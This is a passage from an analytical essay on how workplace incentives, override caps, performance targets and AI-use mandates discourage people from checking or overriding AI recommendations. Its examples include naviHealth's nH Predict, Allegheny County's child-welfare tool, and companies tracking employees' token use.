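An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect came mainly from participants who weren't white, and that white participants showed almost no effect. The Upwork experiment, about twice as large, found no such difference between ethnic groups. The smaller study's result could therefore be due to chance, or it could depend on talking to someone face to face.

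If the same motive operates in an office, protecting workers' pay wouldn't be enough to remove it. Even if an insurer promised that nobody would lose a bonus for following the software, an officer might still override it because she doesn't want a colleague to think she can't make up her own mind.

### Judging people who use AI, and hiding behind it

Almog cites other research that also finds a stigma attached to using AI. Physicians in a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) judged descriptions of other physicians and thought less of the clinical skills of those who relied on generative AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report experimental evidence of penalties for AI users at work. According to Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), respondents to a university survey under-reported their use of AI because they thought it would look bad.

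These findings concern people who use AI at all, not people who accept a particular recommendation. A doctor who consults a chatbot may have chosen to ask for help, whereas the claims officer's employer put the recommendation on her screen. Her manager has little reason to blame her for looking at it, but he may wonder why he employs her if she always agrees with it.

In other circumstances, following an algorithm protects people from blame. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in marginal cases. Almog reads this work as a sign that a recommendation can protect judges if a decision turns out badly.

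Such cover is valuable only if judges expect more blame for departing from the advice than for following it. Two survey experiments with representative samples of Americans found no general tendency to blame a judge more for disagreeing with an algorithm, although respondents who trusted elites more did assign more blame in that case. Judges could still want cover against criticism from colleagues or a newspaper, or they could be wrong about how the public would react.

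### Why the penalties differ

The bonus experiment and the Upwork experiment differed in several ways at once, so no comparison between them can isolate a cause.

| | Bonus experiment | Workers as evaluators on Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators saw | Decisions and outcomes, and in some cases the AI's recommendations | Each worker's accuracy and rate of switching to the AI's answer |
| Whether they knew the results | Yes | Yes, as a percentage |
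| Who was more accurate | The person, in the cases that the press release emphasises | The AI |
| What they decided | A bonus for a past decision | Whom they would prefer to be paired with |
| What the rules favoured | Unclear | Accuracy only |

Evaluators in both experiments knew the results and still penalised people for how they had reached their answers, so knowing the results doesn't explain the difference. The insurer's manager often never learns the result, so any bias he has for or against agreeing with the software could affect his judgement more.

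Relative accuracy doesn't explain the evaluators' judgements either. An evaluator who wanted the best decisions would favour people who follow an AI when it is more accurate than they are and override it when it is less accurate. The evaluators on Upwork knew that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, yet they marked down the people who used it most. The managers in the bonus experiment reportedly punished overrides that had improved the result. The press release doesn't make clear whether these managers knew that the decision-maker had better information than the AI. If they didn't, a successful override would have looked like luck.

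A more promising explanation is the difference in what evaluators could see. On Upwork, a worker switched by giving one answer and then abandoning it, so a high rate of switching showed that she often changed her mind. The claims office has no such record because its officers see the recommendation before they decide. An override is visible in a single file, but Almog acknowledges that in such workplaces it could take days or months to notice who relies heavily on recommendations.

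An office that recorded officers' first answers would make both kinds of behaviour visible. If an officer wrote "pay" and the software then recommended "refuse", she could look unsure if she switched and disobedient if she held firm. Her safest course would be to agree with the software from the start, so she might begin to guess what it would recommend. Asking for a first answer is a common proposal for keeping people's judgement independent, but none of these experiments tested whether it still works when a manager reads the answers afterwards.

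The evaluators also had different tasks. Those on Upwork wanted a good partner, so they had reason to consider what each worker could do unaided, much as the manager does in Weitzner's model. A manager setting a bonus for a decision may instead consider whether the person did what she was supposed to do, and a recommendation gives him an easy standard for judging that. If so, the same manager could admire independence in a job interview and punish it in an annual review. This explanation fits both results, but it is a guess until an experiment varies only the evaluator's task.

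Workplace norms probably matter too. Almog describes a study by Grimon and Mills (2025) of child protection workers who decided whether to send an investigator to a family. Managers encouraged the workers to consult an AI tool during team meetings, and the workers learned in training what information they had that the tool lacked, such as details of the call that reported the family. Their decisions improved, which is unusual in this research. Almog suggests that the encouragement may have reduced the stigma of using the tool, although the study wasn't designed to test that.

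In that setting a worker could agree with the tool without looking weak, and she had a recognised reason to disagree when the call contained something important. Employers who encourage AI use don't always give workers such a reason. Some companies now reward employees simply for using AI, as a later section describes, and an override at those companies may be harder to explain than it was in either experiment.

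### What a manager makes of a reasoned challenge

None of these studies tests whether a manager who sees a challenge and the reason for it thinks the challenger is reluctant to adopt the technology. The evaluators on Upwork saw percentages but no explanation of why anyone had kept or changed an answer. The press release about the bonus experiment doesn't mention whether people could justify an override. Almog suggests that someone who rarely follows an AI system "may appear resistant to technological adaptation", but his experiments don't test this. Burris's participants judged challengers to be less loyal, but those challenges weren't about AI.

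An experiment could test this with the burst-pipe claim. Managers would all read the same file, in which the software recommends refusal and the officer overrides it. One group would also see a note from the officer citing the dates on the hospital letter, a second would see a note saying only that she doesn't trust the software with late claims, and a third would see no note. Each manager would then set the officer's bonus and rate how careful she had been and how willing she was to work with AI.

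The researchers would also need to vary whether managers learned that the override was correct and whether they had chosen the software themselves. If the hospital letter removed the penalty for overriding, an insurer could help a lot by showing the officer's reason next to the overdue file on her manager's screen. If managers who had chosen the software still cut her bonus, better notes wouldn't help much, and someone with less at stake would have to judge her overrides.

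## Limits and targets for overriding

An insurer can tell its officers that they have the final say on every claim and still discourage them from overriding its software. It can limit how often they do so, require a supervisor's approval, ask for written reasons only when they disagree with the software, or track each officer's override rate. Officers keep the right to override under all of these measures, but each measure makes at least one of the steps between noticing an error and changing the decision harder.

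### Four ways to make an override costly

A cap mainly affects whether an officer acts on her doubts. Suppose an office allows three overrides in every 100 files, and five of the 100 recommendations are wrong. Even an officer who spots all five can correct only three, so the catch rate can't exceed 60 per cent. It will probably be lower, because she doesn't know what she will find in later files and may save her overrides for them. In the lenient office described earlier, an officer challenged a recommendation once she thought it had a 0.33 chance of being wrong. If using up an override leaves her another 2 units worse off, that threshold doubles to 0.67.

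Supervisor approval mainly affects the next step, because it adds a person who can say no. It can also delay corrections. Suppose officers used to pay claims on their own authority, and a supervisor now approves 80 per cent of their correct overrides, but a tenth of those approvals come after the refusal letter has gone out. If late approvals count as lost, the office loses 28 per cent of its corrections even if officers attempt as many overrides as before. They will probably attempt fewer if the supervisor also writes their performance reviews.

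If officers must give written reasons only when they disagree with the AI's recommendation, disagreeing takes extra work, so they are less likely to act on a doubt. But a written reason can also help a challenge when it reaches a supervisor, who can see what evidence the officer relied on, such as a hospital letter.

Monitoring override rates also discourages officers from acting on their doubts, especially if nobody tells them what rate is too high. Over time they may notice fewer errors, since an officer who doesn't expect to act on a doubt has little reason to read the file closely.

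### Keeping patients' stays close to a forecast

A target for average results can work like a cap. The best-documented example is naviHealth, which manages care after hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought the company in 2020. Its algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need nursing-home rehabilitation by comparing her with similar people in a database of 6 million. Care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, follow the patient's progress, but only a doctor, the medical director, can refuse further payment.

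Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in articles reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Internal documents they obtained show that the company's target for coordinators was to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the algorithm's forecast in 2022, and under 1 per cent in 2023. The company totalled the days for all of a coordinator's patients, so if the algorithm forecast a total of 100 days for ten people, they could stay 101 days between them. Patients who left early therefore allowed others to stay somewhat longer.

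The allowance was still small. A nursing-home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose stay nH Predict forecast at 13.2 days, although he had a prescription for intravenous medicine for another 16. If a coordinator approved those 16 days and all her other patients stayed exactly as long as forecast, she would need about 1,600 forecast days across her caseload to stay within 1 per cent of the total forecast. That is about 94 patients at 17 days each, the forecast for one man whose file the reporters saw, and his case manager had only 27 patients.

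Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Some said managers questioned whether people who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her account doesn't show that the company would have fired her over the target alone.

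A doctor could still overrule coordinators who did speak up. In 2021, staff complained in internal messages that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Some of the patients in these cases still needed intravenous antibiotics.

The evidence is stronger for the targets than for the punishments. The reporters saw the targets in company documents, but the accounts of discipline come from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. A presentation showed that coordinators met the 1 per cent target early in 2023 but exceeded it by the summer, so the target did not keep every stay to the forecast.

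UnitedHealth rejected the claim that it gives employees incentives to deny care with the tool. It said that medical directors refuse coverage based on Medicare's criteria, and that the 1 per cent target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If a coordinator missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons.

UnitedHealth Group has since argued in court, in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), that medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse care. Coordinators use it to plan patients' discharge and help schedule reviews of whether they still need to stay. Coordinators can approve more days but can't refuse them, so the company argued that their performance targets could not show how doctors made decisions.

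Even if that account is correct, a target could affect who gets care. At a review, a coordinator either approves a longer stay, which counts against her target, or refers the case to a doctor, who may refuse the extension. A doctor who never looked at the forecast would still receive cases that coordinators had referred under pressure to meet the target. The court has yet to hear evidence on whether this happened often.

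### Where the lawsuit stands

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reported their allegation that the technology had a "90% error rate". The figure is widely quoted, but no court has confirmed it. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about two patients in a thousand appealed. Patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, so we can't infer from the reversal rate how many of the other denials were wrong.

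In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims continue. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

The plaintiffs then asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to produce these records, going back to November 2017, for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The court considered the coordinators' records directly relevant, although the company argued that coordinators can't deny care. It postponed deciding whether nH Predict determined coverage.

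The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' case, but naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as an algorithm, so the timing alone doesn't show which of these caused the increase.

Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients in a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, or whether its targets led coordinators to give up on patients who needed more time. The business changed its name to Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial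 case*.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

A naviHealth training document told coordinators that if a nurse said a patient wasn't safe to leave, they should explain that the forecast came from a comparison with similar patients across the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is reasonable if the coordinator is free to act on the answer. But it puts the burden of proof on the person who disagrees with the forecast, because nobody has to show that the comparison fits the patient.

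*From Tool to Agent* describes a similar imbalance in other workplaces. The researchers interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the study calls management, which included a recruiting director and two crew members at a chain. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers then compared who made the decisions, who could contest them and who was held accountable for them.

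In the five management cases, the AI system's output had become the default. People could follow it with little explanation but had to justify departing from it. The recruiting director still had the right to choose someone else, but he said that anyone who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain themselves to the team, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The doctors in the study, by contrast, regarded evaluating and overriding the AI as a normal part of their job.

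Pressure to follow the system didn't always work. One crew member said a visitor came to check whether staff were following the scheduling system and nagged them when they weren't. Staff followed it for a while, then went back to doing what they preferred. A manager who relied on the visitor's reports might think staff had accepted the system when they had only learned to use it while being checked.

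Two bankers described a different problem. The lending software didn't seem to take into account that some customers had gone bankrupt after medical or insurance trouble or a natural disaster. The bankers had few ways to add that information or change the decision, yet they had to explain it to the customer. A rule requiring written reasons would have helped them, because it would at least have given them somewhere to record those circumstances.

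Five management interviews can't show how common the imbalance is or how many overrides it prevents. The type of system also largely coincided with the type of work, so doctors may have felt freer to disagree because of their professional standing rather than because of how their employers had set up the AI. The researchers didn't interview the executives who made those decisions.

In the worker's model, requiring an officer to explain her decision in writing only when she overrides discourages overriding, because she can avoid ten minutes of writing by accepting the recommendation. Requiring an explanation for every decision doesn't affect her choice, because she spends the ten minutes either way. An insurer that wants a record of its officers' reasons could ask for a short note on every file, or on a random sample of files chosen before anyone knows the decision.

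### Supervisor approval in Allegheny County

Two studies of a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania show that people can keep overriding a system even when they need permission, though some feel pressure not to. In 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using an algorithm to score calls about suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. A call screener saw the score and decided whether to recommend an investigation. For the highest scores, an investigation was the default, and only a supervisor could approve skipping it.

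De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a technical fault in the tool's early years. The system had miscalculated some of its inputs, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the correct one. The researchers could later work out the correct scores and compare them with what staff had done.

Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Presumably they could tell from the call or the family's records that the score didn't fit the case. The study shows that staff with good information of their own can still correct a tool's errors under an approval rule, but not how many more they would have corrected without the rule.

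Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, later interviewed and observed call screeners and supervisors at the hotline. Some felt pressure from the organisation not to override the tool too often. They also relied on details the tool didn't have, such as what a caller had said and why the caller might be reporting the family. The interviews record how staff perceived the pressure, not whether anyone was punished for too many overrides. Both findings can be true, because staff could override wrong scores more often than correct ones and still let some errors through to keep their number of overrides down.

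Neither study can show how much freedom the county's screeners have today. The county replaced the original model in late 2018, after the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, and Kawakami and colleagues' interviews are several years old. The Associated Press also reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

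### The managers' case for limits

Managers have good reasons to limit overrides. If one officer pays for a burst pipe and a colleague refuses an almost identical claim, the customer's outcome depends on which officer handled the claim. An officer might also make exceptions for people she knows, or for those who complain loudest. Such favouritism is harder to hide if a supervisor has to approve each exception, or if the officer has to give a written reason that an auditor may read.

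One person's override can also create work for others. A supply-chain analyst in *From Tool to Agent* complained that when colleagues ignore the system's output, it "breaks everything for everyone else".

UnitedHealth's managers also had some justification. For decades, some nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as they could, and sometimes billed for unnecessary care. A former coordinator told STAT that she supported using the algorithm because it aimed to get people home sooner, and most wanted to be at home, where they were less likely to catch an infection. Overrides can also make decisions worse on average, as a later section shows.

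These arguments support requiring a written reason for each override better than they support capping the number. A cap of three overrides blocks the fourth whether the officer is helping a friend or has found a hospital letter, while a written reason lets a supervisor tell the two apart. But a rule that applies only to overrides misses favouritism when the software wrongly recommends paying a friend's claim, because the officer can accept the recommendation without being asked why.

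Following a system's recommendations doesn't necessarily end suspicions of favouritism. A crew member in *From Tool to Agent* wondered why the scheduling system kept giving the same colleague the same station. The colleague might have been faster, but staff couldn't see the system's criteria.

### Why a low override rate proves little

A low override rate can mean that the system is almost always right or that staff have stopped correcting it, and it is hard to tell which from the rate alone. In Poland, for example, job centres began using a computer-scored interview in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in 0.58 per cent of cases.

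The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the scheme, reported several reasons for not overriding a result. Clerks had little time to consider each one, some feared trouble with their superiors, and some believed the computer was more objective than they were. The first two reasons would discourage a clerk who already had doubts, while the third could prevent her from having any. A clerk could also get a different profile by asking a question again or entering an answer differently, which wouldn't count as an override.

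Poland's government abolished the scheme in 2019, but not because of its low override rate. The human rights commissioner had challenged the scheme's legal basis, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified by statute which data to use, instead of leaving this to a ministry. The national audit office had also criticised the scheme.

Three figures are needed to judge a human check, and the override rate is only one of them:

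catch rate = (override rate × override precision) / share of recommendations that are wrong

In an invented comparison, two insurers each process 1,000 claims, and officers at both override ten recommendations.

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 100 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 9 | 9 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Override precision | 90% | 90% |
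| Errors that go through | 3 | 91 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 9% |

The first insurer has a good system and an effective human check, while the second has a poor system and officers who override it only when they are almost certain it is wrong. Checking each company's ten overrides wouldn't reveal the difference, because nine are correct at both. The second insurer would find its 91 missed errors only by re-examining claims on which officers had agreed with the software.

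The same formula gives an upper limit on how well the Polish clerks could have done. Even if every profile they changed had been wrong and they had always chosen the right one instead, they would have caught at least half of the errors only if the computer had misclassified at most 1.16 per cent of people. Nobody measured the true share, and it isn't obvious what the correct profile for a person would be. But an interview of a couple of dozen questions would have to be remarkably accurate to misclassify so few people.

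A low override rate becomes even harder to interpret once managers ask for it, because officers who know their overrides are being counted can override less often even if the software hasn't improved. naviHealth's length-of-stay figures have a similar weakness. If payment stops on the day the algorithm predicted and the patient goes home because she can't afford to stay, the forecast looks accurate whether or not she had recovered.

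## When using AI becomes a measure of performance

An employer can discourage overrides without limiting them, by rewarding people for how much they use AI or how much work they finish with it. When the claims officer reads a hospital letter and rings the customer, she is checking the software's recommendation, but that time adds nothing to her count of closed files or her recorded use of AI. In 2025 and 2026 several large companies made AI use compulsory or said it would count in appraisals, and some have since reversed those decisions.

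### What companies required and counted

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites two early examples. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt its AI coding tools. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given engineers until the end of the week to sign up, held a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't, and fired those without a good reason. Engineers could have met this demand and still checked every line the tools produced before accepting it.

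In an April 2025 memo, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that the company would be "AI first" and would track employees' AI use in performance reviews. According to Entrepreneur's *Duolingo's CEO Sparked Backlash Over Performance Reviews*, staff asked whether he wanted them to "use AI for AI's sake". A year later he said that AI use no longer counted in reviews. WPXI's *Duolingo CEO says company "backtracked" on AI evaluations from performance reviews* quotes his explanation that the company was pushing "something that in some cases did not fit" instead of holding people to results. He kept other parts of the memo, including a halt to hiring contractors for work that AI can do.

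Meta told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would count in their reviews. Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment* reports that workers could also receive labels such as "AI Native" or "AI Enabled", depending on how far they had adopted AI. Some employees began prompting AI tools more often just to raise their numbers. One employee built a leaderboard that ranked the 250 heaviest users by tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count to measure use. The highest individual total was 281 billion tokens in 30 days, according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*. Meta closed the leaderboard because its figures had leaked.

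Later in 2026 Meta told engineers that it wouldn't use token counts or adoption dashboards to measure their impact. A spokesperson said the company had always judged people on their contributions and hadn't used the labels in evaluations, so it is unclear how much ratings ever depended on AI use.

Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and ranked staff by how many tokens they used. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a Financial Times report that some staff automated unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings. Officially the figures didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee said, "Managers are looking at it." Amazon had scrapped the leaderboard by June, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). In October it revised its guideline for software engineers. The title of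 Tilo's (2026) article summarises the company's position: *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. Engineers there have to guess how much the metrics matter when deciding whether to spend an afternoon checking AI output.

Cost was another reason for companies to pull back from pushing staff to use AI. Constantin reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T began capping employees' AI use, and The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) also links the change in incentives to rising bills. But a cap on tokens doesn't give employees more time to check AI recommendations. Duolingo now judges people on results, which helps careful reviewers only if those results include the errors they prevented.

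### Why employers push people to use AI

Employers have reasons for these mandates beyond enthusiasm for AI. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that people may not use AI even when they have access, because they prefer their routines, don't want to spend time learning, or fear losing their jobs if they prove AI's worth. Requiring a minimum level of use can get them through the awkward first weeks. It can also lead people to fake their use, as happened at the company Gong and colleagues studied. The next section covers that company's sales results.

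Results from He and colleagues support the case for persistence. At the software company they studied, developers who took up AI tools produced an estimated 1.5 times their previous output after three months and 2 times after nine. Someone who gave up after a few weeks would have missed much of that gain. But the developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the estimate may partly reflect who persisted. He and colleagues also cite interview research in which employers undermined the gains they wanted by raising expectations without giving people time to learn.

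In The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia argues that AI will rewrite how people work and that companies should get employees into the habit of using it heavily. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market, calls the result "management-mandated overconsumption". Neither position depends on whether anyone checks the output, and a token count doesn't show whether anyone does.

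### How a careful reviewer can score like a non-user

In a hypothetical claims office, Ruth and Colin each work a 40-hour week with the same software, and their manager counts the files they close. Colin accepts every recommendation and spends eight minutes on each file. Ruth spends another twelve minutes on each file comparing the recommendation with the documents.

| | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
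| Minutes per file | 20 | 8 |
| Files closed in a week | 120 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations among them (5%) | 6 | 15 |
| Errors she or he corrects | 5 | 0 |
| Errors that go through | 1 | 15 |

If an officer working without the software also needs 20 minutes a file, she would close 120 files, the same as Ruth. To a manager who believes that AI should more than double output, Ruth's count looks like that of someone who refuses to use it. In the worker's model, the measure raises d, the worker's loss from making a challenge, because every check now sets Ruth back by the one and a half files Colin would have closed in that time.

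Whether the insurer should prefer Ruth depends on how often the software is wrong. Handling Colin's 300 files as she does would take an officer an extra week and a half and cost perhaps £1,500. If she caught five errors in six, as in the table, and each cost £600, her checks would save £7,500 with 5 per cent of recommendations wrong. With only 0.5 per cent wrong, they would save £750, so checking every file would waste money. Colin closes 300 files in both cases, so he ranks first on the manager's count whether or not that is good for the insurer.

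A count of AI use has a similar fault. If the manager counted requests to the software, Colin would score two and a half times as high as Ruth, because making telephone calls and reading hospital letters would not count. Ruth could raise her score by asking the software to summarise each letter, but then she would be relying on it for the evidence against its own recommendation.

### Twice as much code and less human review

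He and colleagues had access to the records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to double their output within twelve months with the help of AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product.

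The records cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of developers also grew, so the total volume rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many requests to handle.

The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Automated review, in which an AI system comments on the change, rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives the following rough picture for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

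| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, and the number that people approved without comment almost tripled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

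Careful review was also slow. After their first human review, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to finish than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing human review, partly through automatic approval, rather than by reviewing faster. The official target did not record any of this or credit reviewers for useful comments, and a reviewer who held up a colleague's change lowered that colleague's count.

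The share of pull requests the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. This figure is weak evidence about quality, because a merge means only that a change passed review, and reviews had become lighter.

Reversions are more informative because they undo changes the company has already merged, usually ones that caused trouble. They made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start, which is evidence against a sudden rise in obvious faults. People who submitted AI-written changes also did not go on to submit an unusual number of bug fixes. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or human review may never have stopped many serious errors.

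But a flat reversion rate can't show that the code was as good as before, for several reasons:

- Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and fewer people had read the code.
- Developers often repair a faulty change with a new one, which doesn't count as a reversion.
- Code that is hard to understand or maintain may cause trouble only years later.
- A flat rate hides a growing number. If 2 in every 100 changes were reversions and volume tripled at the same rate, there would be 6 where there had been 2.

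He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They also can't say how much of the loss of review the target caused. Output barely changed at the announcement and rose mainly as each developer adopted the tools. The review figures cover a single company with no comparison, so AI tools might have overloaded its reviewers even without a target.

Evidence from other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 of them and finds that humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for most of it.

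### When the AI is an "employee"

Some companies promote AI by presenting it as a colleague. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, most of them in the United States. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or work charts. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager says that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made the mistake.

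To test whether such labels affect checking, Wiles and colleagues gave managers five documents with deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Human resources managers received job descriptions, and finance managers received budget documents. The researchers told one group that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. They told a second group that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The analysis includes 813 managers.

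Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to how well managers reviewed the documents. It mattered only for those whose companies already had AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | 42% |
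| Share they gave to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of her flags that were correct. The 16 per cent drop quoted in news reports is a drop in this score. The managers could lose money by asking for another reviewer after they had found most of the errors. Many of their requests were still sensible, because these managers had missed more errors and their decisions about when to ask matched their performance better. The label weakened their own checking but made them more likely to ask for another reviewer. Whether the company would be worse off depends on how carefully the next reviewer checks, and the experiment didn't include one.

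The affected subgroup was small, with only about 60 managers under each label if it made up 23 per cent of the 813. Wiles and colleagues also couldn't assign managers to companies at random, so something else about those workplaces might explain the result, although company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not. Managers at these companies were actually more likely than others to say they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly (66 against 59 per cent).

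Summaries have made the finding sound more general than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from the consulting firm that employs most of the researchers, reports 18 per cent fewer errors found but doesn't mention the subgroup. In Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles advises making a named person responsible for every agent's work.

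### Exaggerating AI's use and hiding its mistakes

Two surveys from September 2026 suggest that many employees tell managers what they think managers want to hear about AI. Visier, which sells workforce analysis software, questioned 1,000 workers in the United States. ITPro's *Faking it* reports that 48 per cent admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, and 45 per cent felt pressure to use AI tools. Visier's head of research said that exaggeration was more likely where employers had set mandates or people felt judged on how they used AI.

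Visier benefits if employers conclude that they don't know what their staff are doing, and "exaggerating" could mean anything from inventing a skill to rounding up a number. But if the figure is roughly right, Ruth's manager is comparing her with colleagues who overstate how much the software does for them. ITPro also quotes a consultant, Martin Hartley, who recommends setting expectations for quality, speed and errors, and allowing for time spent checking and correcting outputs. Allowing for that time would help Ruth, whose twelve minutes a file currently count as slow.

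The other survey came from GoTo, which sells IT software and so has a commercial interest in how companies manage AI. IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture* reports that GoTo surveyed knowledge workers and IT leaders, but doesn't give the sample size. Thirty-one per cent of employees felt unspoken pressure to keep quiet about AI-related mistakes. Another 14 per cent said they had reported an AI error to a leader, who told them to keep it quiet.

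The 14 per cent could understate the problem. If it is a share of everyone questioned and only half had ever reported an error, leaders told 28 per cent of those who did to keep quiet. But a leader who says this may still correct the mistake and only want to keep it from a client. The challenge then succeeds for that client, although colleagues don't learn to look for the same fault. GoTo's chief commercial officer, Peter Mahoney, blamed pressure to support the idea that AI is delivering results, which he said comes from companies wanting to seem forward-looking.

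### Losing credit after disclosing AI use

Employees who report their AI use honestly can also be penalised for it. Entrepreneur's *Did AI Help With the Work?* retells two cases from Business Insider. In one, Aubrey, a healthcare analyst in New York, had worked for over a year on a project, making minor use of the chatbot Claude. Her manager, who wanted her to give Claude more credit, interrupted her presentation to tell senior leaders that she had built the project in a minute with AI. A few weeks later, the manager cited the presentation in a negative annual review.

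Deepak, who works in IT at a large technology company, told his managers that AI agents were doing his routine coding. He said they then began to credit AI with everything he did well, which delayed a promotion he was expecting.

These are two employees' accounts, without their managers' side, and they can't show how common the problem is. But they fit Almog's finding that evaluators marked people down when they could see them relying on AI. An employee whose company counts tokens may therefore need to show heavy AI use on the dashboard, then play down AI's role in her work when she asks for promotion.

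Much of the work that Aubrey's manager overlooked was judgement. Aubrey had gathered the issues, drafted alternatives and worked out what each change would mean. Managers can easily overlook the work of checking an AI system's output too, because a correct final document looks the same whether the software got it right or a person fixed its mistakes.

According to Entrepreneur, many workers now hide how they use AI from their bosses. This lets them keep the credit for their work but makes the work harder to check. If an officer doesn't disclose that software drafted the reasons in a refusal letter, the supervisor who approves the letter may assume the officer has read the whole file.

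## When the challenge is wrong, and how to tell

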